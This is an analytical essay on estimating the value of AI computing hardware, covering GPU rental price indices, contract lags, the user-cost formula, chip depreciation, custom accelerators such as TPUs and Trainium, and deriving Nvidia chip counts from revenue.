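One-year rental prices fell by almost half between early 2023 and October 2025. The midpoint of the range then rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, by March 2026, although many people in the industry had expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to growing demand, especially from AI agents and image and video generation. Higher memory prices had also raised server prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new data centres.

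In October 2025, the composite index for the H100 was $2.84 an hour, about 1.7 times the same firm's one-year midpoint for that chip and month. Renting a million H100s for 8,000 hours a year would cost $13.6 billion at the one-year price and $22.7 billion at the composite price.

The gap was similar for 2025 as a whole. One-year contracts averaged $1.85 and the composite averaged $3.16, again a factor of 1.7, using quarterly figures for January to June and monthly figures for the rest of the year. We can't use this ratio to convert one series into the other, because it changes over time. The composite was 2.2 times the one-year midpoint in late 2023 and only 1.2 times in March 2026.

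Idle time could account for much of the gap. A company that charges $2.84 an hour but finds customers for only 60% of the hours earns about as much as it would from a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour.

By March 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out, leaving little idle time. The one-year price had risen by 38% since October, but the composite had fallen by 1%. An analyst who followed only the composite would have missed the shortage and measured a different growth rate for spending than one who used the one-year price.

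### Advertised prices and what customers pay

Advertised on-demand prices can stay the same in a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that a provider usually sets a fixed price and lets the share of its chips that are rented vary. It cuts the price if too many chips are idle and raises it if all of them are rented and it expects that to continue. Advertised prices therefore stay flat for long stretches and then change suddenly, often only after contract prices have moved.

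When a provider is sold out, its advertised price is only what existing customers pay. A new customer has to wait or find another provider, and may pay much more. In early 2026, some customers were paying $14 an hour for B200s, a Blackwell model, on Amazon's spot market, although spot capacity is usually the cheapest. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for clusters of 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left.

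If few listings are available, the median advertised price may be one that hardly anyone can get, so it helps to check availability along with the price. In Sarı's data for November 5, 2026, the provider confirmed that the GPU was available in 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These are shares of listings, so they don't show how many chips were free, and for some models most listings give no information about stock.

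Discounts also make what customers pay lower than advertised prices. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised H100 rate in EconoTimes was 29% above the transaction index. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly because they cover different providers and periods, so the 29% gap doesn't measure the typical discount. Large customers who negotiate privately may pay even less.

The problem is worst for hyperscalers, which have most of the chips and the highest advertised prices. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training image models with spot GPUs, reports that H100s at Amazon, Google and Microsoft averaged $10.08 an hour on-demand and $2.87 on the spot market in June 2026. Spot prices ranged from $1.78 to $4.98. Valuing a million hyperscaler H100s at the on-demand average for 8,000 hours gives $80.6 billion, over four times the $18.8 billion implied by March's one-year midpoint.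 The lower figure is much more believable because a company that needs thousands of GPUs for a year has little reason to pay the on-demand rate.

### What a quote includes

Two quotes for an H100 can cover different things. The price always includes the GPU and usually some ordinary processors and memory, but storage, fast networking and technical support may cost extra. The September prices in *AquiLLM* exclude storage, networking and engineers' time. Sarı's medians combine different versions of a GPU, which can rent for different amounts. The H100, for example, comes as a plug-in card and as a module with faster links to other GPUs.

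Pricing is becoming more varied. *Agora* (2025), a paper that proposes charging for the resources a job consumes, surveys six neoclouds and four hyperscalers. Several already bill by the second, with separate charges for GPUs, CPUs and memory. *Agora* notes that price lists don't show how much customers spend under each arrangement.

AI developers with five-year deals often rent "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's software. They also influence the cluster's design, including its storage and network. A five-year price can therefore be lower than an on-demand price because it includes less software and support, or higher because it includes a better network. We can't treat the whole difference as a discount for commitment.

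Prepayment is easier to adjust for. SemiAnalysis' prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. If that prepayment covers a quarter of each month's bill, a customer on a one-year contract pays that quarter six months early on average. At a 10% annual cost of capital, this adds about 5% to that quarter, or 1.25% to the whole bill, so a $2.00 price is equivalent to about $2.03 with no prepayment. On a five-year contract, the same terms add about 6%, because the customer pays that quarter two and a half years early on average.

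To estimate a total that covers all the computing services around the chip, it is best to use a quote for a complete cluster with networking and power. If storage is charged separately, we can either include it for every chip or leave it out for all of them. Including it for only some chips would make those chips look more valuable just because their providers lay out their bills differently.

### New contracts and contracts in force

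A price index shows what a customer would pay to start renting now. Most customers are partway through a contract and pay the price set when they signed it, so the average price across existing contracts lags behind the market.

SemiAnalysis' price history is detailed enough to estimate the lag for one-year contracts. If customers sign the same number of contracts each month, all at the midpoint of that month's price range, the average price of contracts in force is the average of the last 12 monthly midpoints.

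| H100, one-year contracts | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a new contract | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| Average of contracts in force | $1.90 | $1.88 |

The price of a new contract rose by 38% in five months, but the average price of contracts in force fell slightly, because cheaper contracts were still replacing those from late 2024 and early 2025 for much of that time. Using the new-contract price would have understated customers' actual payments by about 10% in October and overstated them by 25% in March.

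The average price under real contracts would lag the market price by a different amount. It catches up sooner if the number of chips is growing quickly, because recent contracts count for more, and later if contracts are longer. There is little direct evidence on the prices in force. However, SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before, even though the market price had fallen a long way and partly recovered in between.

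The average price across contracts in force is best for estimating how much users pay cloud companies. The price of a new contract is better for estimating the rental value of the chip stock, because it shows what an owner could earn by renting the chips out today. For example, when Google uses a chip for its own work in March 2026, it gives up the rent it could have charged under a new contract that month, regardless of what its cloud customers agreed to pay a year earlier. For a yearly total, we should average the new-contract price over the year, giving more weight to months with more chips installed.

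Even this price comes from the small share of chips that are newly rented in a given month. If hyperscalers also rented out the chips they now keep for themselves, rents would presumably fall. The result therefore values chips at current market rents, and owners would probably collect less if they rented out everything at once.

### Pricing each chip model separately

In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite prices were $3.68 an hour for a B200 and $2.82 for an H100. The B200 cost 1.3 times as much, but it performs about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second. Dividing $3.68 by 2.3 gives $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent, 43% less than the H100 price.

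By late 2026 the advantage had shrunk or disappeared, depending on the index.

| | SemiAnalysis, spring | Sarı, early November | EconoTimes, November 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.82 | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 | | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $3.68 | $7.99 | $9.52 |
| B200 per H100-equivalent | $1.60 | $3.47 | $4.14 |

A B200 was still 11% cheaper per H100-equivalent than an H100 on Sarı's figures, but 40% more expensive on the EconoTimes figures. The EconoTimes prices call for some caution, because the H200 price had jumped by 14.7% in a week. Even so, both November sources put the B200 at two to three times the H100's hourly price, so the spring ratio of 1.3 is out of date.

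The H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But its extra memory made it 18% more expensive than an H100 in Sarı's data and 2.3 times as expensive in the EconoTimes figures.

Relative prices can also change within months. Tunguz (2026) found that the gap between B200 and H200 rental prices had narrowed to $0.28 an hour by November 2025, two months after the B200 came to market, but was back to $1.80 in spring 2026. A ratio between two GPUs' prices therefore needs updating as often as the prices themselves.

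Averaging across models creates another problem. Sarı's median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but much of the apparent rise came from newer models joining the group. The group contains the B200, the B300, AMD's MI300X and the RTX 5090, and only the MI300X was on the market at the start. In November 2026 the MI300X rented for $2.92, and the median of $5.45 was halfway between that and the B200's $7.99.

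Valuing every H100-equivalent at the H100's rent can greatly distort a spending estimate. A fleet of one million H100s and one million B200s amounts to 3.3 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet is available for 8,000 hours, this method gives $74.4 billion at spring prices, 43% more than the $52.0 billion from pricing each model separately. At the late-November prices in EconoTimes, it gives $77.9 billion, 22% less than the $99.8 billion from separate pricing. No fixed correction to the H100 price would work in both periods. Each model needs its own price from the same period, and models that nobody rents out need a different method.

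## Working out a rental value where there is no market price

If nobody openly rents out a chip model, we can estimate its user cost instead. User cost is also a check on existing rents, because a rent far above the cost of ownership needs an explanation.

### The user-cost formula

A chip's owner has three kinds of cost. The money tied up in the chip could have earned a return elsewhere, the chip loses value during the year, and it needs electricity, maintenance and staff. Per hour, that gives:

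user cost = installed cost × (required return + yearly loss of value) ÷ 8,760 + hourly operating cost

The installed cost includes the chip's share of the server and the network. Suppose it comes to $35,000 per GPU, the owner requires a 10% return, and operating costs are $0.30 an hour. If the GPU loses 20% of its value in a year, the annual capital cost is 30% of $35,000, or $10,500, which is $1.20 an hour. Adding operating costs gives a user cost of $1.50 an hour. If the GPU loses 35%, the annual capital cost is $15,750 and the user cost is $2.10 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a commercial model of the cost of running an AI cloud, uses much the same inputs: the server purchase, power, data centre space, the cost of capital and the chip's remaining value.

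The formula spreads the cost over all 8,760 hours in the year, so the resulting hourly rate has to be multiplied by 8,760. With 8,000 available hours, the equivalent rate is $1.64 instead of $1.50, because multiplying $1.50 by 8,000 would leave out 9% of the cost.

The user cost falls as the chip ages because less money is tied up in it. The table continues the example for five years, with operating costs held at $0.30.

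| Year of the chip's life | Loses 20% a year | Loses 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| 2 | $1.26 | $1.47 |
| 3 | $1.07 | $1.06 |
| 4 | $0.91 | $0.79 |
| 5 | $0.79 | $0.62 |

When chips lose value faster, new chips cost more to hold and old chips cost less. Raising the loss rate from 20% to 35% increases the average user cost by 40% for a brand-new fleet, but by only 9% for a fleet with equal numbers of chips in each year of life. The AI chip stock has grown so fast that most chips are young, so the loss rate matters more than it would in a mature industry.

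The required return depends on who is borrowing. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, published by SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report that CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan that Meta backed, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. Using 5.9% instead of 10% lowers the user cost by $0.16 an hour. But lenders typically fund only 70–80% of a GPU purchase, and shareholders require a higher return than lenders do. If debt at 5.9% funds three-quarters of the chip and shareholders require 20% on the rest, the average required return is 9.4%.

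The installed cost should be today's price, which may differ from what the owner paid. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) compares several ways to value a chip. Historical cost is easy to audit but soon out of date. Exit value is what a buyer would pay now, and replacement value is the current cost of the same computing capability. Either of these can go into the formula. Value in use is the cash that the chip will earn inside the business. It can't go into the formula, because outsiders don't know it and it depends on the rental value we are trying to estimate.

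### When rent should equal user cost

Suppose a GPU has a user cost of $1.50 an hour and rents for $3.00 an hour. Its owner earns $13,140 a year above the required return on a $35,000 investment. Other companies would want to buy GPUs and rent them out, and the extra supply would push the rent down. If the rent were below $1.50, companies would stop buying until it recovered. Rent should therefore settle near user cost if owners compete, can get as many chips as they want, and correctly predict how fast the chips will lose value.

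Chips were in short supply in 2026. Nishball and colleagues write that chip production was the main constraint early in the year, and that financing had become one of the biggest obstacles by July. Lenders generally wanted a five-year contract backed by a financially strong company, so a neocloud that hoped to serve customers on one-year terms had trouble borrowing. A GB300, the newer Blackwell model, rented for about $6.75 an hour on one-year terms and about $4.00 an hour at a price fixed for six years. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a neocloud that could buy GB300s and rent them out a year at a time would earn a return of 40.7% a year. Without a shortage, competitors would soon have driven that return down.

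The same model gives a rough estimate of cost. Nvidia has started to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum income. In one example near the low end, the guarantee averages $2.36 per GPU-hour over six years. A neocloud that earned only this minimum would break even or lose slightly, so owning and running a GB300 costs about $2.36 per hour before any return on investment. The six-year market price was 70% higher.

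Rent can also differ from user cost when predictions are wrong. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), Silicon Data found B200s selling for 158% of their original price in October 2026. If a $35,000 GPU gained 58% in a year and we entered the gain as a negative loss, the user cost would be minus $1.62 an hour. Nobody would have rented out a GPU at that rate, because nobody could count on the gain. We should use the loss that owners expect and include the higher resale price in the installed cost. This raises the user cost from $1.50 to $2.19 an hour if owners still expect to lose 20% a year.

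### Ownership cost and rent in studies of AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on rent being equal to the cost of ownership. They use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether AI companies can substitute researchers' work for computing power. This requires a price of compute for each company in each year, but the companies owned many of their GPUs rather than renting them.

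They match each company with a cloud provider, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and take that provider's rental rate from Epoch AI's data. They then choose the GPU the company was probably using, for example A100s (the generation before the H100) for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024, and convert the hourly rate into a price per unit of computation. They admit to "guesswork" about the exact mix of GPUs. Their estimate of research compute is even rougher, because they assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

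Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the GPU market isn't competitive, because Nvidia dominates it. The rent on a GPU can still equal the cost of owning it, because a high Nvidia price raises both. The two stop being equal when companies can't buy enough GPUs even at Nvidia's price.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford, found that cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as those based on ownership. The growth rates were similar, at 2.5 times a year using cloud prices and 2.4 times using ownership costs. Whitfill and Wu also cite an Epoch AI paper, but as evidence that ownership and rental costs are "fairly similar".

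An error of the same factor of two in every compute price would do little harm to Whitfill and Wu's main estimate. They regress the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of wages divided by the compute price, and the result they want is the slope. Doubling every compute price shifts the line without changing its slope, although it would double an estimate of spending. Errors that vary between years or companies matter even for Whitfill and Wu. When they calculate compute prices differently as a check, their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Compute and labour substitute for each other easily only if this value is above 1.

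Cottier and colleagues' ownership method was close to the user-cost formula. They estimated the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking behind 41 leading AI models, and assumed the hardware lost 28% of its value a year, to match how fast new GPUs had been improving in performance per dollar. They charged each training run for the value its chips lost during the run, plus electricity. A $35,000 chip that started a run one year after purchase would be worth about $25,400 at that point, and the run would cost about $0.93 per chip-hour before electricity.

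The rental method multiplied chip-hours by a cloud price, usually the rate for a three-year commitment. Custom quotes from cloud companies had shown that customers could pay much less than the listed price.

Part of the twofold gap arises because the ownership method left out a required return and the costs of data-centre buildings and the people who run them. Adding a 10% return would raise the average ownership cost by about 28% and shrink the gap to a factor of about 1.6.

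The ownership estimate was closer to the known cost for one model and the cloud estimate was closer for another, so the comparison didn't show which method was better. The final training run of BLOOM, an open research model, cost about $1.2 million, compared with an ownership estimate of under $1 million and a cloud estimate of about $2 million. Meta's logbook for its OPT-175B model implied a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an ownership estimate of $0.7 million and a cloud estimate of $1.5 million. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for an ownership estimate at 0.3 to 4 times the central figure.

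### How fast chips lose value

The yearly loss of value is the most disputed number in the formula. Fortune (2026) reports that hyperscalers spread the cost of AI hardware over roughly five or six years in their accounts. With equal yearly charges, that is 17–20% of the purchase price a year.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the chips' true useful life is two to three years. According to National Law Review, Burry estimated that using that lifespan would cut the big cloud companies' reported profits by more than $176 billion over 2026–2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they stay useful. In the $35,000 example, the first-year user cost is $1.37 an hour with a six-year life and $2.03–2.70 with Burry's range.

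In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate. Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In its filing, quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon gave the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, as the reason.

The chips rarely wear out in that time. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud shut down its last P100s nine years after launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Staff at one US research cluster replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Breakdowns therefore explain less than one percentage point of the yearly loss.

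But Burry could still be right about value even if chips keep working for many years. A chip that loses 35% of its value each year is worth 3% of its original price after eight years, and it may still be running. Zeoli makes the related point that a GPU earns most of its money early, which equal yearly depreciation charges don't reflect.

Fortune quotes Brightman, a critic of the hyperscalers' accounting, who uses a different test. Under this test, a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating costs and the cost of capital. This is a good test of whether the purchase was worthwhile, but not of when the chip stops having a rental value, because an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep renting it out as long as the rent covers operating costs and nothing more profitable could use the same power and space.

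Market prices are better evidence, though they are patchy. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) gives prices of $10,000–15,000 for new A100s in 2023 and $2,800–4,500 for used ones in April 2026. These prices imply a loss of 23–43% a year over roughly three years, or 34% a year using the midpoints. The company trades in used hardware, and it doesn't show which sales its figures come from. One-year H100 rents fell more slowly, by about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025.

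Then rents for old chips rose. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's H100 index was $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, up 22% in a month. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had turned to the H100. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave had signed contracts for A100s running into 2029, nine years after that chip's launch.

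Some of this demand may last. SiliconANGLE expects companies to move older training chips to less demanding work such as inference, although it expects accounting lives to shorten from six years to five. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that models anyone can download and run keep older GPUs useful by offering a cheap alternative to the leading companies' services. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now talks of a life of at least eight years, though he has a commercial interest in a high estimate because Nvidia sells the chips.

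However, the shortage probably explains much of the rise. The earlier table gives a user cost of $0.79–0.91 in the fourth year for an H100 bought for $35,000 in 2023. In mid-October 2026, the transaction index in EconoTimes was $2.74, at least three times as much. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply.

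A user-cost estimate can reasonably assume that a GPU loses 20–35% of its value each year. The low end is close to the fall in H100 rents up to October 2025, and the high end is close to the midpoint for used A100s. One year of rising prices is weak evidence that the rate is near zero.

### Testing on-demand prices with payback periods

A quick way to test a rent is to calculate how soon it would pay for the hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, does this for Nvidia's GB200 rack, which has 72 GPUs. It estimates the cost of the rack at $3.0 million, or $4.5 million with land, buildings, electrical systems and cooling. In October 2025, Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle listed on-demand prices that came to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a full rack. Electricity, maintenance and other operating costs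 were $0.19 million a year, or $0.30 per GPU-hour.

On these figures, a rack that customers rented all year would pay for itself in five to eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that payback takes around a year, with a considerable margin of error. Their calculation leaves out idle time, failed GPUs, discounts on long contracts, company overheads and the cost of cloud software. It also leaves out extra income from storage and networking.

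The table shows how much the answer depends on the price. It uses their cost of $62,500 per GPU, including the building, and assumes every hour is rented. The GB300 rows are approximate because that system costs somewhat more.

| Rent | Price per GPU-hour | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, on-demand, October 2025 | $16.00 | 5 months |
| CoreWeave, on-demand, October 2025 | $10.50 | 8 months |
| GB300, one-year contract, July 2026 | $6.75 | 1.1 years |
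| GB300, six-year contract, July 2026 | $4.00 | 1.9 years |
| SemiAnalysis' B200 composite, spring 2026 | $3.68 | 2.1 years |

A payback of eight months implies very large margins. With a 10% return and a 20–35% loss of value, the user cost of a GB200 is $2.44–3.51 an hour. At $10.50 an hour, the owner would cover that cost and have 67–77% of revenue left. The true margin would be larger, because the calculation assumes the building loses value as fast as the chips.

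Neoclouds don't seem to earn nearly this much on most of their business. Nishball and colleagues model a neocloud's profit before tax at 14.8% of revenue with cheap loans and 5.4% with expensive ones. The most likely explanation for the eight months is that few customers paid the listed price for a whole year. Using the listed price for every GB200 would have made the spending estimate nearly three times as high as using the $3.68 composite.

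The July 2026 prices are harder to dismiss because customers were actually signing one-year contracts at rents that would repay the cost of the hardware in little more than a year. Some owners were therefore making very large profits from the shortage by then, but most of the market was on longer contracts at lower prices.

HardverFokusz.hu also reports a payback period of under a year, based on annual revenue of $40 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt runs 435,000 GB200 GPUs, that is $10.50 per GPU-hour, the same as CoreWeave's on-demand price a year earlier. The revenue may include sales of AI services as well as rent, and applying the figure to every gigawatt in the world would be unwise.

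### TPUs and Trainium at market rent or at cost

Hyperscalers pay much less for their own chips than for Nvidia's. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. The chip has about 66% of an H100's rated speed, so this works out to roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $25,000 for an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, or $5,200 per H100-equivalent.

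These chips still need servers, networks and power. If the rest of the hardware costs $10,000 per H100-equivalent for each chip type, the installed cost is $35,000 for an H100 and $16,000 for the same speed in Trainium2s. With the same returns, operating costs and loss rates as before, the user cost per H100-equivalent is $0.85–1.12 an hour for Trainium2 and $1.50–2.10 for the H100. Trainium2 chips therefore cost more than half as much as an H100 to own and run, although their purchase price is only a quarter as much for the same speed. The TPUv7's user cost is $1.89–2.49 per chip-hour.

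A chip's cost can be defined in several ways. Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600–5,500 to make, and that most of the difference between that and the $12,000 Google pays is profit for Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Google's user cost should include that profit, because Google pays it. To price the older TPUv4, Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost of about $2,200, which excluded research and development, and an equivalent GPU price of about $12,100. The result was about $5,200. Epoch AI more recently estimated that Google paid $3,400.

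The table shows what a million Trainium2s would be worth for a year under different methods. The rents come from Knowledge Hub Media's *Amazon Trainium Chips for Sale?*, which reports second-hand that Trainium rents for roughly $1 an hour and an H100 for roughly $3. The rental rows use 8,000 hours for the year, and the cost rows use 8,760.

| Method | Per chip-hour | One million chips for a year |
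|---|---|---|
| User cost, 20% yearly loss | $0.56 | $4.9 billion |
| User cost, 35% yearly loss | $0.74 | $6.5 billion |
| Trainium's own rent | $1.00 | $8.0 billion |
| H100 rent, adjusted for speed | $1.98 | $15.8 billion |

The case for market rent is the same as for owner-occupied homes. If Google replaced its Nvidia GPUs with TPUs that did the same work, a total based on cost would fall sharply even though Google had as much computing as before. Amazon could also rent its chips to someone else, and it does. Amazon says Anthropic's models run on more than one million Trainium2s, out of about 1.4 million that Amazon had installed by early 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Trainium2 is sold out and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, estimates the chip business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it sold its 2026 output to Amazon's cloud division and outside customers.

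However, the H100's rent includes Nvidia's high margin, which Amazon and Google designed their own chips partly to avoid paying. Valuing Trainium at the H100's rent would include that margin even though nobody pays it. Jassy's $50 billion is hypothetical for the same reason, and the price would presumably fall if Amazon offered all those chips to outsiders. Customers also have to adapt their software to a less common chip, which may be why Trainium rents for about half of what its speed would suggest.

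User cost is better for measuring what Amazon and Google give up to have this computing power, while market rent is more consistent for measuring the rental value of the world's chips. Trainium has its own rent, so about $8 billion is the best of the four figures for a million Trainium2s, even though the $1 rent is poorly documented. For a chip without its own rent, user cost is a reasonable lower limit and the speed-adjusted H100 rent is a reasonable upper limit, unless the chip has much more memory or faster links than an H100.

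## Estimating chip numbers from company sales

Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, but they report revenue. Dividing the revenue from a chip model by its average selling price gives the number sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset, last updated on November 24, 2026, covers six chip designers. The method works best for Nvidia, which reports the most about its sales. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI has to start from a supplier's accounts, and for Amazon and Huawei it relies on other evidence.

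### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, divided into compute and networking. Compute is mainly GPUs and servers, while networking covers the cables and switches that connect them. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, including $102.3 billion for compute. Epoch AI starts its estimate of chip numbers from the compute figure.

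That revenue includes about $2 billion that Nvidia earned in 2024 from selling software and renting out computing power. Subtracting this leaves $100.3 billion in hardware sales.

Epoch AI next divides the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, so Epoch AI estimates one from what executives tell investors. China provided about 13% of revenue, which Epoch AI assigns to the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the last quarter of the fiscal year. Epoch AI assigns the rest to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

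Epoch AI then divides each amount by an average selling price. It gives each price as a range and uses the geometric mean of the two ends as the central value. For Hopper chips in 2024, the range is $25,000–32,000, so the central price is the square root of 25,000 × 32,000, or about $28,300.

| Fiscal year to January 2025 | Revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $76.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.71 million |
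| H20 | $13.0 billion | $12,200 | 1.07 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million |
| Total | $100.3 billion | | 4.07 million |

Epoch AI does the calculation quarter by quarter, but this shorter version comes close to its results. In a January 2026 release, Epoch AI estimates sales for calendar 2024 at 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.96 million H20s and 0.20 million B200s. The B200 figures differ because the fiscal year includes January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter, so it counts a third of the B200s from the quarter that includes January 2025 towards 2025.

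Reuters provides a partial check on the H20. It reported that analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million, with revenue of over $12 billion.

### What a chip sells for

The average selling price is harder to estimate than the revenue. An "H100 price" can mean the price of the GPU alone or one GPU's share of the price of a complete server. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and that the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. The table divides the $76.3 billion of Hopper revenue by different reported prices.

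| Reported price | Per GPU | Implied number of Hopper chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPU alone, after price cuts, September 2024 | $20,000–23,000 | 3.3–3.8 million |
| GPU alone, May 2023 | $24,000 | 3.2 million |
| Epoch AI's central price for 2024 | $28,200 | 2.7 million |
| Whole server, May 2023 | $34,000 | 2.2 million |
| Whole server, public listings | $35,000 | 2.2 million |

The right price to use is Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU, which depends on who builds the server. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro buy GPUs from Nvidia and assemble most of the servers themselves, so much of the money for the other parts does not go to Nvidia. When Nvidia sells a complete server, it receives more per GPU. According to a 2023 article, complete H100 servers made up an estimated 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would mean that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of that revenue.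 Epoch AI therefore sets its prices somewhat above those reported for GPUs alone and well below those for whole servers.

Nvidia mostly sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. That price includes many network switches, which Nvidia counts as networking revenue, so dividing compute revenue by the full rack price would give about 20% too few GPUs. Networking was 18% of data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2025, and deducting that share from the rack price leaves $36,400–39,900 per GPU. This deduction is probably too large, since Nvidia also sells networking equipment that goes outside the racks. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000–42,000.

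Volume discounts create a similar error. The biggest customers buy most of the chips and pay the least per chip, so public prices are higher than the average price paid. Public listings for H100 servers have stayed at around $35,000 per GPU, but SemiAnalysis estimated that by 2025 hyperscalers were paying about $23,700 per GPU for the whole server. Apple, which isn't among the largest buyers, reportedly paid $3.7–4 million for each GB300 rack, while HSBC analysts estimated a typical price of $3 million.

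The average price can also change when customers switch chip models. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000 and adds about $4,000 to the price. Sales of H200s may therefore have kept the average Hopper price up while the H100's price was falling, but Nvidia doesn't say how many of its Hopper sales were H200s.

### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Jensen Huang disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped outside China through October, so the model can be tested against his figures. The last row of the table converts both counts at Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell GPU. That rate is based on the GB200, which is rated about 10% higher than a separate B200.

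| Through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The estimated total number of chips is almost exactly right because the undercount of Blackwell chips offsets the overcount of Hoppers. The two errors offset each other less in computing power because Blackwell chips are faster.

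Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because it counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. Each Blackwell GPU has two dies, so the slide's figure is equivalent to 3 million GPUs by the usual definition. Using the 6 million without adjustment would double the estimated number of Blackwell chips. The same mistake is possible with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, because Nvidia counts its dies in the same way. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

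Rounding can't explain the gap between Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate and Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million GPUs equals about 5.1 million dies, which Nvidia would have rounded to 5 million, and a chief executive talking to investors is more likely to round down than up.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8.7 billion at $29,000 each. At the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, that would buy about 220,000 Blackwell GPUs, enough to close about half of the gap. But Nvidia's comments on the split between generations were fairly specific, so there may not be that much revenue to reassign.

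The Blackwell price could also be too high. Epoch AI prices all these GPUs as GB200s and GB300s, although Nvidia sold some cheaper versions. If the revenue allocation is right, an average price of about $33,000 would give 3 million GPUs.

The Hopper numbers are weaker support for the model than the 8% difference suggests. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. The model gets close to 4 million only because it uses prices nearer to $30,000. Some of the extra $26 billion probably came from servers, software and the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU that Epoch AI leaves out, but none of these is clearly large enough to explain the gap. One analyst, for example, forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. A price of nearly $30,000 may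 work for converting revenue into chips, but it is probably higher than what buyers paid for each one. Epoch AI uses $25,000 when it calculates the cost of all H100s and H200s.

Epoch AI also knew Nvidia's figures when it chose the Hopper prices. According to the dataset's changelog, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing this would have pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. Because the Hopper estimate was partly calibrated to Nvidia's count, the 15% miss on Blackwell is better evidence of how well the model works on its own.

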